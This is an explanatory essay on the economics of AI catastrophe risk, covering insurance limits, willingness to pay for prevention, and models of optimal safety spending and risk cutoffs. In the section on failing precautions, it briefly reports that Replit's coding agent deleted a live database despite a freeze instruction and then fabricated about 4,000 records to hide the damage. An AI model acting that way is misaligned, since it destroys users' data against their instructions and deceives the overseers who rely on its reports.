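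Insurers cover regional disasters with money from elsewhere, since a hurricane in Florida doesn't make people in Japan poorer. As Cook and Graham explain, fair insurance depends on a large group of potential insurers whose total wealth stays the same whether or not the loss occurs. A global catastrophe would leave no such group. Flåm observes that workers can cover small, recurring losses, such as a few days' missed pay, by saving in good times for bad ones. People couldn't spread the loss from a global catastrophe over time in this way, because it would happen once and be permanent.

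Prevention doesn't have this problem, and a shared risk can even make it more worthwhile, because a precaution that prevents a global catastrophe protects everyone, while a lock protects only one house. Cook and Graham value such protection by adding up what it is worth to each person, and that sum doesn't depend on whether they would all have suffered the loss together.

### What AI insurers cover and exclude

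Since 2025, insurers have been deciding how much AI risk to accept. Leung and colleagues judge whether a risk is insurable by six tests, condensed from criteria Berliner published in 1982. The loss should happen by chance. Insurers should be able to estimate its probability and size, and one customer's loss should be largely independent of another's. The largest possible loss should have a limit. Both sides should find the premium acceptable, and the policyholder should not have caused the loss on purpose. The risk that an AI on an airline's website invents a refund policy passes most of these tests. The risk of a global AI catastrophe fails at least two, because customers' losses would not be independent and the largest possible loss would have no limit.

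Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against gradual declines in AI models' performance. Armilla launched an AI policy in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's of London, and it advertises cover for false statements by AI. Coalition advertises cover for deepfakes. These findings come mostly from insurers' public statements, and the contracts may cover less.

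Many other losses fall under older policies that don't mention AI. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, these policies accounted for over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026, and insurers had not priced the risk. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and many co-authors work for insurers or brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon, so their employers would gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

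Insurers are now removing some of this unpriced cover. Since January 2026, a standard form from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of such forms. Businesses can instead buy separate AI policies, which cover risks such as false statements, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies pay at most $50 million, and the largest users will need 10 or 100 times as much.

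Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. Even losses in the low tens of billions would strain insurers. For comparison, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, the attacks of September 11, 2001 about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion. Amodei's botnet would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the $50 billion threshold, so private insurance could pay for only a small part of it.

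The main obstacle to insuring AI is correlated losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Leung and colleagues, that insurers could absorb one very large loss but can't readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues consider correlation the only truly new limit on insuring AI.

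Governments can cover some risks that private insurers can't. Under American law on nuclear accidents, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, perhaps with leading developers insuring one another. They also believe businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the insurance industry cooperates, a forecast that serves their employers' interests. Their statement that "no institution can insure extinction risks" is more persuasive because they are admitting a limit to the market they want to expand.

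### What money cannot replace

Cook and Graham study things that money can't replace, such as a spouse, good health or family snapshots. They measure the value of such a thing to its owner in two ways. The ransom is the most the owner would pay to get it back, and the compensation is the least the owner would accept to give it up. If the market sells a perfect replacement, both equal its price. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and both usually rise with the owner's wealth.

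One of their utility functions shows how far the insurance a person would buy can be from the value they place on protection. For example, someone might have $500,000 and a utility equal to the natural logarithm of their wealth, plus ln 2 as long as they keep some irreplaceable thing. They would pay a ransom of up to $250,000 for it and would want $500,000 in compensation for its loss. Yet they would buy no insurance on it, even at a fair price, because losing it would make them less happy but not poorer, so an extra dollar would be worth the same to them whether or not they lost it.

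They would still pay to protect it. Losing it would lower their utility by ln 2, or about 0.69. At their level of wealth, that is equivalent to about $347,000, so they would pay roughly $3,500 to lower the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Cook and Graham prove that for any irreplaceable thing that people value more as they get richer, the amount of insurance they would buy at a fair price understates what prevention is worth to them. Someone who measured the value of avoiding extinction by the demand for insurance against it would get zero.

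Smaller disasters combine both kinds of loss. After a botnet attack, money could buy new servers and pay staff to restore the data, so the comparison with insurance holds for those losses. If people died because hospitals lost power, a payout could support their families but not bring back the dead. A planner would have to value preventing those deaths separately, for example by using the value of a statistical life.

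### A cost without a market price

A homeowner can ask several insurers for quotes, and each will tell her the premium and the payout. Nobody sells a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a developer has to estimate for itself both what a pause would cost and how much risk it would remove. The homeowner can also use the quotes to check her own judgment, since high premiums from several competing insurers may mean that she has underestimated the risk, but the developer has no quotes to check its estimates against.

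Even for ordinary AI losses, past claims are a poor guide to the right premium. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, so claims records quickly become outdated. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates, from noisy data, that incidents fell by about 80 percent relative to usage between 2023 and 2025. But the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. An insurer that looked only at how often incidents occurred would have thought the risk was falling. Still, insurers can sometimes price a risk with little data. According to Trout and colleagues, they priced the risk of nuclear accidents remarkably accurately as early as the 1970s, with very few accidents to learn from.

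Some researchers have proposed using catastrophe bonds to put a price on AI disasters. Investors in such a bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand indicates how likely they think it is. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because AI companies know much more about the risk than investors do. The bonds also couldn't reveal the chance of extinction, however well informed the investors were. Even full repayment would be worth nothing to them after extinction, so they would want no extra interest for bearing that risk.

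Insurance prices can guide decisions about smaller disasters, but they leave out much of the damage. The September 11 attacks cost the United States about $150 billion, of which the loss of lives and property made up only about $56 billion. Most of the rest came from consumers' fear and lost business. An insurance premium that reflected only the direct damage from an AI disaster would understate what society should spend on preventing it.

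### Precautions that fail or backfire

If the homeowner's house burns down, a solvent insurer owes her the sum in the contract, but a precaution may simply fail. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a live database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the damage. A 1991 study by Briys and others, described by Courbage and colleagues, found that a more risk-averse person may spend less on efforts to limit losses when those efforts might fail, because the worst possible outcome is to pay for protection and then suffer the full loss anyway. Suppose a cyberattack would leave a firm with $20 billion. If the firm spends $5 billion on a backup system that fails, it will have only $15 billion left when it most needs the money.

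A precaution can also increase the danger. Fire insurance makes fires more likely only if it makes the owner careless, but a pause in AI development could let a less careful rival take the lead. Developers can find many faults in precautions against smaller disasters by testing them beforehand. For example, a company can practice restoring its systems from backups and fix whatever goes wrong. No one can rehearse a global catastrophe, so any estimate of the chance that a pause would work has to rely on judgment.

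The plain cost-benefit test can account for the chance that a precaution fails or backfires. The $3 billion delay in the earlier example was worth $5 billion because it was certain to halve a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion. If the delay has only a 50 percent chance of working and otherwise does nothing, it is worth $2.5 billion, less than it costs. If it also has a 10 percent chance of adding a percentage point to the risk, it is worth $1.5 billion.

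## How much to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe

In a plain cost-benefit test, a precaution is worth the size of the loss times the reduction in its probability. For someone averse to risk, it is worth their willingness to pay, which is the most they could pay for it without lowering their expected utility. Risk aversion can raise or lower this amount when the loss is money, and a higher γ usually lowers it when the risk is death.

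### A lower chance of losing money

Suppose someone with wealth *w* has a chance *p*₀ of losing *L*, and a precaution would lower that chance to *p*₁. The most they would pay for it is the amount *d* that satisfies

(1 − *p*₀)*u*(*w*) + *p*₀*u*(*w* − *L*) = (1 − *p*₁)*u*(*w* − *d*) + *p*₁*u*(*w* − *L* − *d*)

Courbage and colleagues use this equation in their survey of research on prevention. The cost *d* appears twice on the right because the person pays it whether or not the loss happens.

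As an illustration, take wealth of 100 and a possible loss of 90, the same proportions as for the firm in the earlier example. Each column of the table shows what a cut of one percentage point is worth from a different starting point:

| γ | From 2 to 1 percent | From 99 to 98 percent | From 1 percent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no risk aversion) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
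| 2 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 83.3 |

A risk-neutral person pays 0.9 in every case. Someone with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) pays more than twice that amount when the loss is unlikely, but only a quarter of it when the loss is almost certain, because they will probably end up with only 10 and don't want to reduce that to 9.

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person doesn't always spend more on prevention. For a simple (quadratic) utility function, they found that risk aversion increases prevention if the chance of the loss is below one half and reduces it if the chance is above one half. The variance of the outcome is greatest when the chance is exactly one half, so lowering a small chance makes the outcome more predictable, while lowering a large one makes it less predictable. Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié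 and François Salanié found in 1999 that other utility functions also have a threshold, but its level depends on the function.

The threshold can be very low. In the first column of the table, willingness to pay falls as γ rises from 2 to 3, although the chance of the loss is only 2 percent. At γ = 10, the person pays less than someone who doesn't mind risk. Extremely risk-averse people care mostly about the worst outcome, and paying for a precaution that might fail makes that outcome worse. Only a precaution that removes the risk entirely, as in the last column, avoids this problem. So the common intuition that risk aversion favors prevention is right for unlikely losses if the aversion is moderate, but it can be wrong if a loss would leave the person with very little.

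Prudence also matters. In economics, a prudent person saves more when their future income becomes riskier, which happens when the third derivative of their utility function is positive. Everyone in the table with γ above zero is prudent. Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier showed in 2005 that when the chance of a loss is around one half, a prudent person spends less on prevention than a risk-neutral one. Near one half, a small cut in the probability barely changes the variance, and the prudent person would rather keep the money to help them face the risk.

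This result depends on the cost and the possible loss falling in the same period. Mario Menegatti found in 2009 that it reverses if people pay for prevention first and face the risk later, as a company does when it delays a model this year to prevent a cyberattack next year. Suppose the person in the table pays out of one year's income of 100 and has another 100 when the danger arrives. Cutting the probability by one percentage point is then worth the amount in the last column, whatever the starting probability, and that amount rises steadily with γ. In practice, a company that spends money on a precaution has less in reserve when an attack comes, so the true value lies between the two cases.

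### A lower chance of death

Money left over after a fatal catastrophe is worthless, so the cost of a failed precaution no longer matters. With the utility of death set at zero, the terms for the bad outcome drop out, and willingness to pay is the *d* that satisfies

(1 − *p*₀)*u*(*w*) = (1 − *p*₁)*u*(*w* − *d*)

Here *w* is a year's consumption and *d* is the amount given up in every remaining year of life. How much is worth giving up depends on how much better living is than dying. According to Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. On the earlier scale, where today's consumption is 1, a year of life therefore has a utility of 6.

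Removing a 10 percent risk of immediate death is worth a tenth of that utility, so people should accept any sacrifice that leaves them with a utility of at least 5.4. They would give up to 60 percent of their consumption if utility had no curvature, 45 percent at γ = 1, 37.5 percent at γ = 2, and about 33 percent at γ = 3.

γ describes only how the value of consumption changes with its amount. The figure of six already reflects how much people mind the risk of dying, since it comes from choices they make about such risks. Once that figure is fixed, a higher γ only makes it more painful to give up a large part of one's consumption, so more risk-averse people pay less to avoid death. The difference nearly disappears for a small risk. Removing a 1 percent risk is worth between 5.5 and 6 percent of consumption for every γ from 0 to 3.

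A higher starting risk of death also increases what people would give up to lower it by one percentage point, the opposite of its effect when only money is at stake. At γ = 1, people would give up about 6 percent of their consumption to lower the risk from 2 to 1 percent, but 95 percent to lower it from 99 to 98 percent. The second cut doubles their chance of surviving, and they would probably die without using any money they kept. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Someone as pessimistic about AI as Eliezer Yudkowsky should therefore accept a much larger sacrifice for each percentage point than someone who thinks the risk is small, though the plain cost-benefit test values each point equally.

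Higher curvature (γ) makes it harder to justify precautions that reduce present consumption, but easier to justify those that give up future gains. Suppose a precaution would eliminate a risk of extinction. If it permanently halved everyone's present consumption, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 12 percent at γ = 1, 17 percent at γ = 2 or 25 percent at γ = 3. If it instead prevented everyone's consumption from doubling, the risk would need to be above only 10, 8 or 6 percent, respectively. This threshold falls because doubling consumption adds less to the utility of a year when γ is higher.

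AI precautions can impose either kind of cost. Safety research uses engineers and computers that could otherwise produce things people enjoy now. A pause during which existing models keep running mostly means giving up the extra benefits that newer models would have brought. A higher γ therefore weakens the case for very expensive safety programs but strengthens the case for such a pause.

### Jones's estimate

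In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much the present generation should pay to make extinction less likely. He assumes that AI will be developed.

Jones starts with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts believe AI is at least that dangerous, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. Using an earlier model, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that people would have been willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

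In his second argument, he values a life at about $10 million, as American agencies do when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000). The sum is so large because avoiding the risk protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to 5 or 6 percent of GDP a year. But this is the value of removing the risk completely, and it doesn't show how much risk a given amount of money would remove.

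Jones's model adds that missing piece. A typical person divides their income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for a period of perhaps ten years. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

where β discounts the future slightly. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done if consumed. Jones rearranges this condition to show that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers:

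- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent
- the risk that remains
- the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption

He gets the last number, about 180, by dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying that by a risk of 1 percent and a deliberately low 0.01 for the first number gives 1.8 percent.

For more exact results he has to assume how well spending works. In his baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 percent. No amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

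| Assumption changed | Best spending (percent of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Starting risk is 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| 80 percent of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
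| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Better safety methods don't always justify more spending. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, society could spend less than in the baseline and still end up safer. Risk aversion (γ) changes optimal spending surprisingly little. Jones doesn't vary γ, but solving his equation with other values gives about 18 percent of GDP at γ = 1 and 14 percent at γ = 3. As with any lethal risk, a higher γ reduces willingness to pay because the money comes out of present consumption.

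In some cases the best level of spending in the model is zero, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. Examples include a starting risk of 0.1 percent, or spending that is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. To allow for such cases, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent. These averages depend on the ranges he chose, and he had no data on how well safety spending works.

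Jones's practical recommendations are more modest. In slides from August 2025, he said that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. By January 2026, in an interview with Stanford's business school reported by Gilson (2026), he was recommending at least 1 percent, or more than $310 billion a year.

### A problem with the baseline

Jones's baseline fails a simple cost-benefit test. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $86,000 per person and lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The recommended program, which spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, would cost about $136,000 per person for a benefit of about $33,000.

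The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts ten years of safety spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when comparing it with the value of life. If the model counted all ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending would be 15.8 percent of GDP at a starting risk of 10 percent, rather than at 1 percent. It would be 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent, the median answer in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, and zero below a risk of about 2.4 percent. These figures are recalculations from Jones's published equation, not results he reported. The same change would make optimal spending zero in far more of his simulations.

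The case for spending $100 billion doesn't depend on this model. That sum would pass the plain test if it lowered every American's risk of death by about 3 in 100,000. It is hard, though, to find $100 billion worth of precautions that would lower the risk that much. Jones assumes in the baseline that safety is extremely expensive, so only a large risk is worth reducing.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other objections when he discussed the paper in 2025. He thinks the comparison with Covid is weaker than it looks, because the pandemic was clearly killing people and the cost of limiting it was well defined. He suggests also comparing AI with climate change, whose trends are more predictable and whose disasters are more concrete than AI's. Yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. But what a country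 spends on climate change or Covid is weak evidence of what it should spend.

Lashkari also doubts the survey estimates of AI risk. Answers may depend on how researchers frame the questions, and people tend to judge small probabilities badly. He quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction designed and funded the main survey. The harm of extinction may differ from the combined harm of everyone's deaths, and some catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of power, might kill nobody. The value of a statistical life isn't enough to determine how bad such outcomes would be.

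Lashkari's objection about costs matters most for a pause in AI development. Jones treats safety spending as separate from development, so people give up only consumption. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. A developer that slows down loses future products, and Jones's model leaves out that loss. The model also doesn't let people learn about the danger as AI improves and adjust their spending in response.

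### A cheaper package of precautions

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion by considering much cheaper precautions. They define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at 17 percent over a century. If the risk is the same every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

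They propose a set of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in risk using the methods government agencies use to value lives. Agencies either ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk or infer it from their behavior, for example from what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages, and European agencies tend to rely on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

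Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of a life, $7 million. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average if a catastrophe killed five-ninths of the population. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefits only after ten years. Discounting the benefits at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points a better estimate, and that makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the main official value of a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

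The difference from Jones's baseline comes mostly from assumptions about how well precautions work. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate implies a cost of about $4 trillion for each percentage point of risk removed, while Jones's baseline implies more than $120 trillion. Neither figure is based on the measured effect of a program. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That seems a low bar, but people have little experience judging whether measures would meet it.

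Their package is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance would get at most about $10 billion. By their conservative method, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. A pause that cost the United States $1 trillion would have to lower the risk by about 150 in 100,000, or 0.15 percentage points.

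Since a precaution in one country can protect people everywhere, several countries could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill.

None of this requires concern for people who might be born in the distant future. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage over arguments from longtermism, which gives great weight to the long-run future. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from their citizens for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept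 that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more than governments do today, without requiring such sacrifices.

Risk aversion hardly affects the calculation because the package costs about 0.1 percent of American GDP a year, which is too little to noticeably change what a dollar is worth to people. The plain test works well for precautions of that size once someone has valued the lives at stake.

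### Most of the world's consumption, every year

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner acting for all of humanity after AI has taken over every kind of work and made consumption grow by 30 percent a year. They ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be sure of a safe outcome.

At γ = 1 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption each year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even if the risk is only 1 percent immediately and another 1 percent 50 years later, the planner would always give up at least 10 percent. For γ above 1, Growiec and Prettner say that the planner would either refuse to build such AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, and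 cite an estimate of $50 million for 2020.

Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption would leave people with an eighth of it. That would be unbearable today, but if consumption grew by 30 percent a year, they would be back at today's level after about seven years and far above it soon afterward. Most of the sacrifice would come from wealth that people don't have yet, so the 87.5 percent figure is a poor guide to how much they should give up now, when AI hasn't made them rich.

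The results for higher γ depend on an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption falls to a bare minimum. Their published figures fit a minimum of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for an American. At γ = 1, this makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Lashkari's slides. The multiple rises to about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2.

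In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with γ = 1.5, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 percent. The planner in the first case is cautious mainly because life is worth so much compared with consumption. They warn that it is unclear whether a γ estimated from people's everyday choices should govern decisions about extinction, and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

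Even a correct estimate of willingness to pay wouldn't show that society spends too little on safety. The estimate is the most that guaranteed safety would be worth, and no such guarantee is available. To justify a budget, Growiec and Prettner would also need to know how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones at least tries to model.

### More than one catastrophe

Society faces other possible catastrophes besides AI, and large precautions against them all compete for the same income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society can't decide on these precautions one at a time, even if each passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

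In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them, and γ is 2. If only one of them existed, society would pay up to 33 percent of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent it. When both exist, preventing just one is worth 40 percent, because the other would leave people poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. Preventing both is worth 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent from adding their separate values.

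Now suppose that preventing each one costs 35 percent. Each seems worth preventing on its own, since society would give up 40 percent to do so. But after paying for the first, society would give up only 33 percent of what it has left to prevent the second. The best policy is to prevent one and accept the other. Choosing the most serious catastrophe first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest.

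Higher risk aversion (γ) makes this effect stronger. Suppose society faces many small catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption but costs 1.5 percent. Society should prevent 17 of them if γ = 2, but only six if γ = 4. Each payment leaves people with less to consume, and the higher γ is, the more the next payment lowers their welfare. A person with a high γ gives up a smaller share of their consumption to avoid death for the same reason.

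These examples involve lost consumption, but the problem also arises when people die. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption and estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10 percent of consumption a year. A society that gave up 87.5 percent of its consumption for safe AI would have to take that 10 percent from the 12.5 percent it had left.

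The problem disappears when the costs are small. A $10 billion program of AI safety research would barely change what Americans can afford, so the government can judge it without first deciding what to do about pandemics. But before agreeing to a long halt to AI development that cost several percent of GDP a year, a government would need to consider what else it might have to pay for, including protection against climate change and nuclear war.

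## How much risk of extinction faster growth could justify

Besides its direct cost, a pause delays or prevents the gains from advanced AI, possibly the largest rise in living standards in history. If the gains are big enough, some chance of extinction might be worth accepting to get them. The highest chance worth accepting is the risk cutoff, and a precaution that gives up the gains makes sense only if the actual chance of extinction is above that cutoff.

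Charles Jones calculated such cutoffs with two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), before he turned to safety spending. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), but the figures here come from the 2023 version. He describes the annual risks he used as "completely made up". In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. A cutoff of 5 percent means that someone with particular values should refuse a 6 percent risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

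### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, a planner acting for everyone can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g*. Each year the AI runs also carries a hazard δ, the chance that it kills everyone. The planner decides only how many years, *T*, to leave it on. To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e⁻ᵟᵀ, and the survivors consume *c*₀eᵍᵀ every year from then on. With the utility of death set at zero, the planner maximizes

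e⁻ᵟᵀ × *u*(*c*₀eᵍᵀ)

The size of the population and the discount rate would only multiply this expression, so neither affects the best *T*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ*u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). The left side is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the utility of the extra growth. Jones rearranges this using the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

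*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

The planner should switch the AI off when *v*(*c*) reaches *g*/δ. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

Jones takes today's *v* to be 6, as in the earlier examples, based on consumption of about $40,000 per person. He sets *g* at 10 percent, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and δ at 1 percent. With these values, the planner should keep going until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

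How much growth that takes depends on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), *v* is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold (e⁴). At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴, or 33 percent. For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

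At γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 11/7, or 1.57. The planner switches the AI off after four and a half years and accepts a 4.4 percent chance of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption. At γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2.4 percent.

Neither planner gains much on average. The gamble raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7 with logarithmic utility, and from 6 to 6.08 at γ = 2. The planner with γ = 2 would therefore lose little by refusing the gamble altogether, but running the AI for the full 40 years would lower that planner's expected utility to about 4.7.

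If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. This result is sensitive to the consumption figure. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones put consumption at $56,000 per person, which would make *v* about 4.5. A planner with logarithmic utility would then run the AI at the 2 percent hazard for a little over five years.

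Logarithmic utility leads to stranger results when the AI is safer. For example, at a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the planner would leave the AI on for 140 years, until consumption had grown more than a millionfold, and would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner would leave it on for 11 years at the same hazard and accept a total risk of 5.3 percent, and at a hazard of 0.1 percent the total risk would be only 2.6 percent. But high growth with a low hazard may not be possible because, as Jones points out, the AI most able to transform the economy is probably also the most dangerous.

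This model overstates the AI's net benefit by assuming that the economy does not grow while the AI is off. Suppose instead that ordinary growth of 2 percent a year resumes once the planner switches the AI off, and that growth and extinction risk accumulate year by year. The AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would also destroy all future ordinary growth. With logarithmic utility and a 2 percent discount rate, the best policy is to run the AI, with its 1 percent annual hazard, for 10 years at a total risk of 9.5 percent, instead of for 40 years at 33 percent. The planner would not switch the AI on at a 1 percent discount rate or, if γ = 2, at any discount rate below 7 percent. These illustrative calculations use Jones's other inputs.

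### A single gamble

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth and replaces the switch with one irreversible choice. Adopting AI brings a one-time chance δ that everyone dies immediately. If humanity survives, growth is faster forever and the danger is over. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, giving later dates less weight. If this total is *U*₀ without AI and *U*₁ with it, adopting AI is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The risk cutoff is therefore

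δ* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

People can also name a cutoff without a formula. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it might be as high as 2 percent. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. He had not given one, but when a critic pressed him, he said the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction was also around 2 percent.

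Aaronson thinks the AI race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, a benefit that Jones's calculations omit. An AI that removed a 2 percent risk of extinction from other causes would roughly offset a 2 percent risk that it caused extinction itself, even without counting the gains from faster growth.

Jones's cutoffs are easiest to work out by hand for the most extreme growth, a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. At γ = 2, this raises the utility of a year of life from 6 for the average American today to its ceiling of 7.

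Jones discounts the future at an effective 2 percent a year. Half comes from ordinary mortality, and half is the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate. At that rate, one unit of utility every year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50. The singularity is therefore worth 7 × 50 = 350.

Without AI, utility starts at 6 and rises toward 7 as consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The shortfall from the ceiling starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year. Discounting reduces it by another 2 percent a year, so the discounted total is 1/0.04, or 25. A future without AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1 percent.

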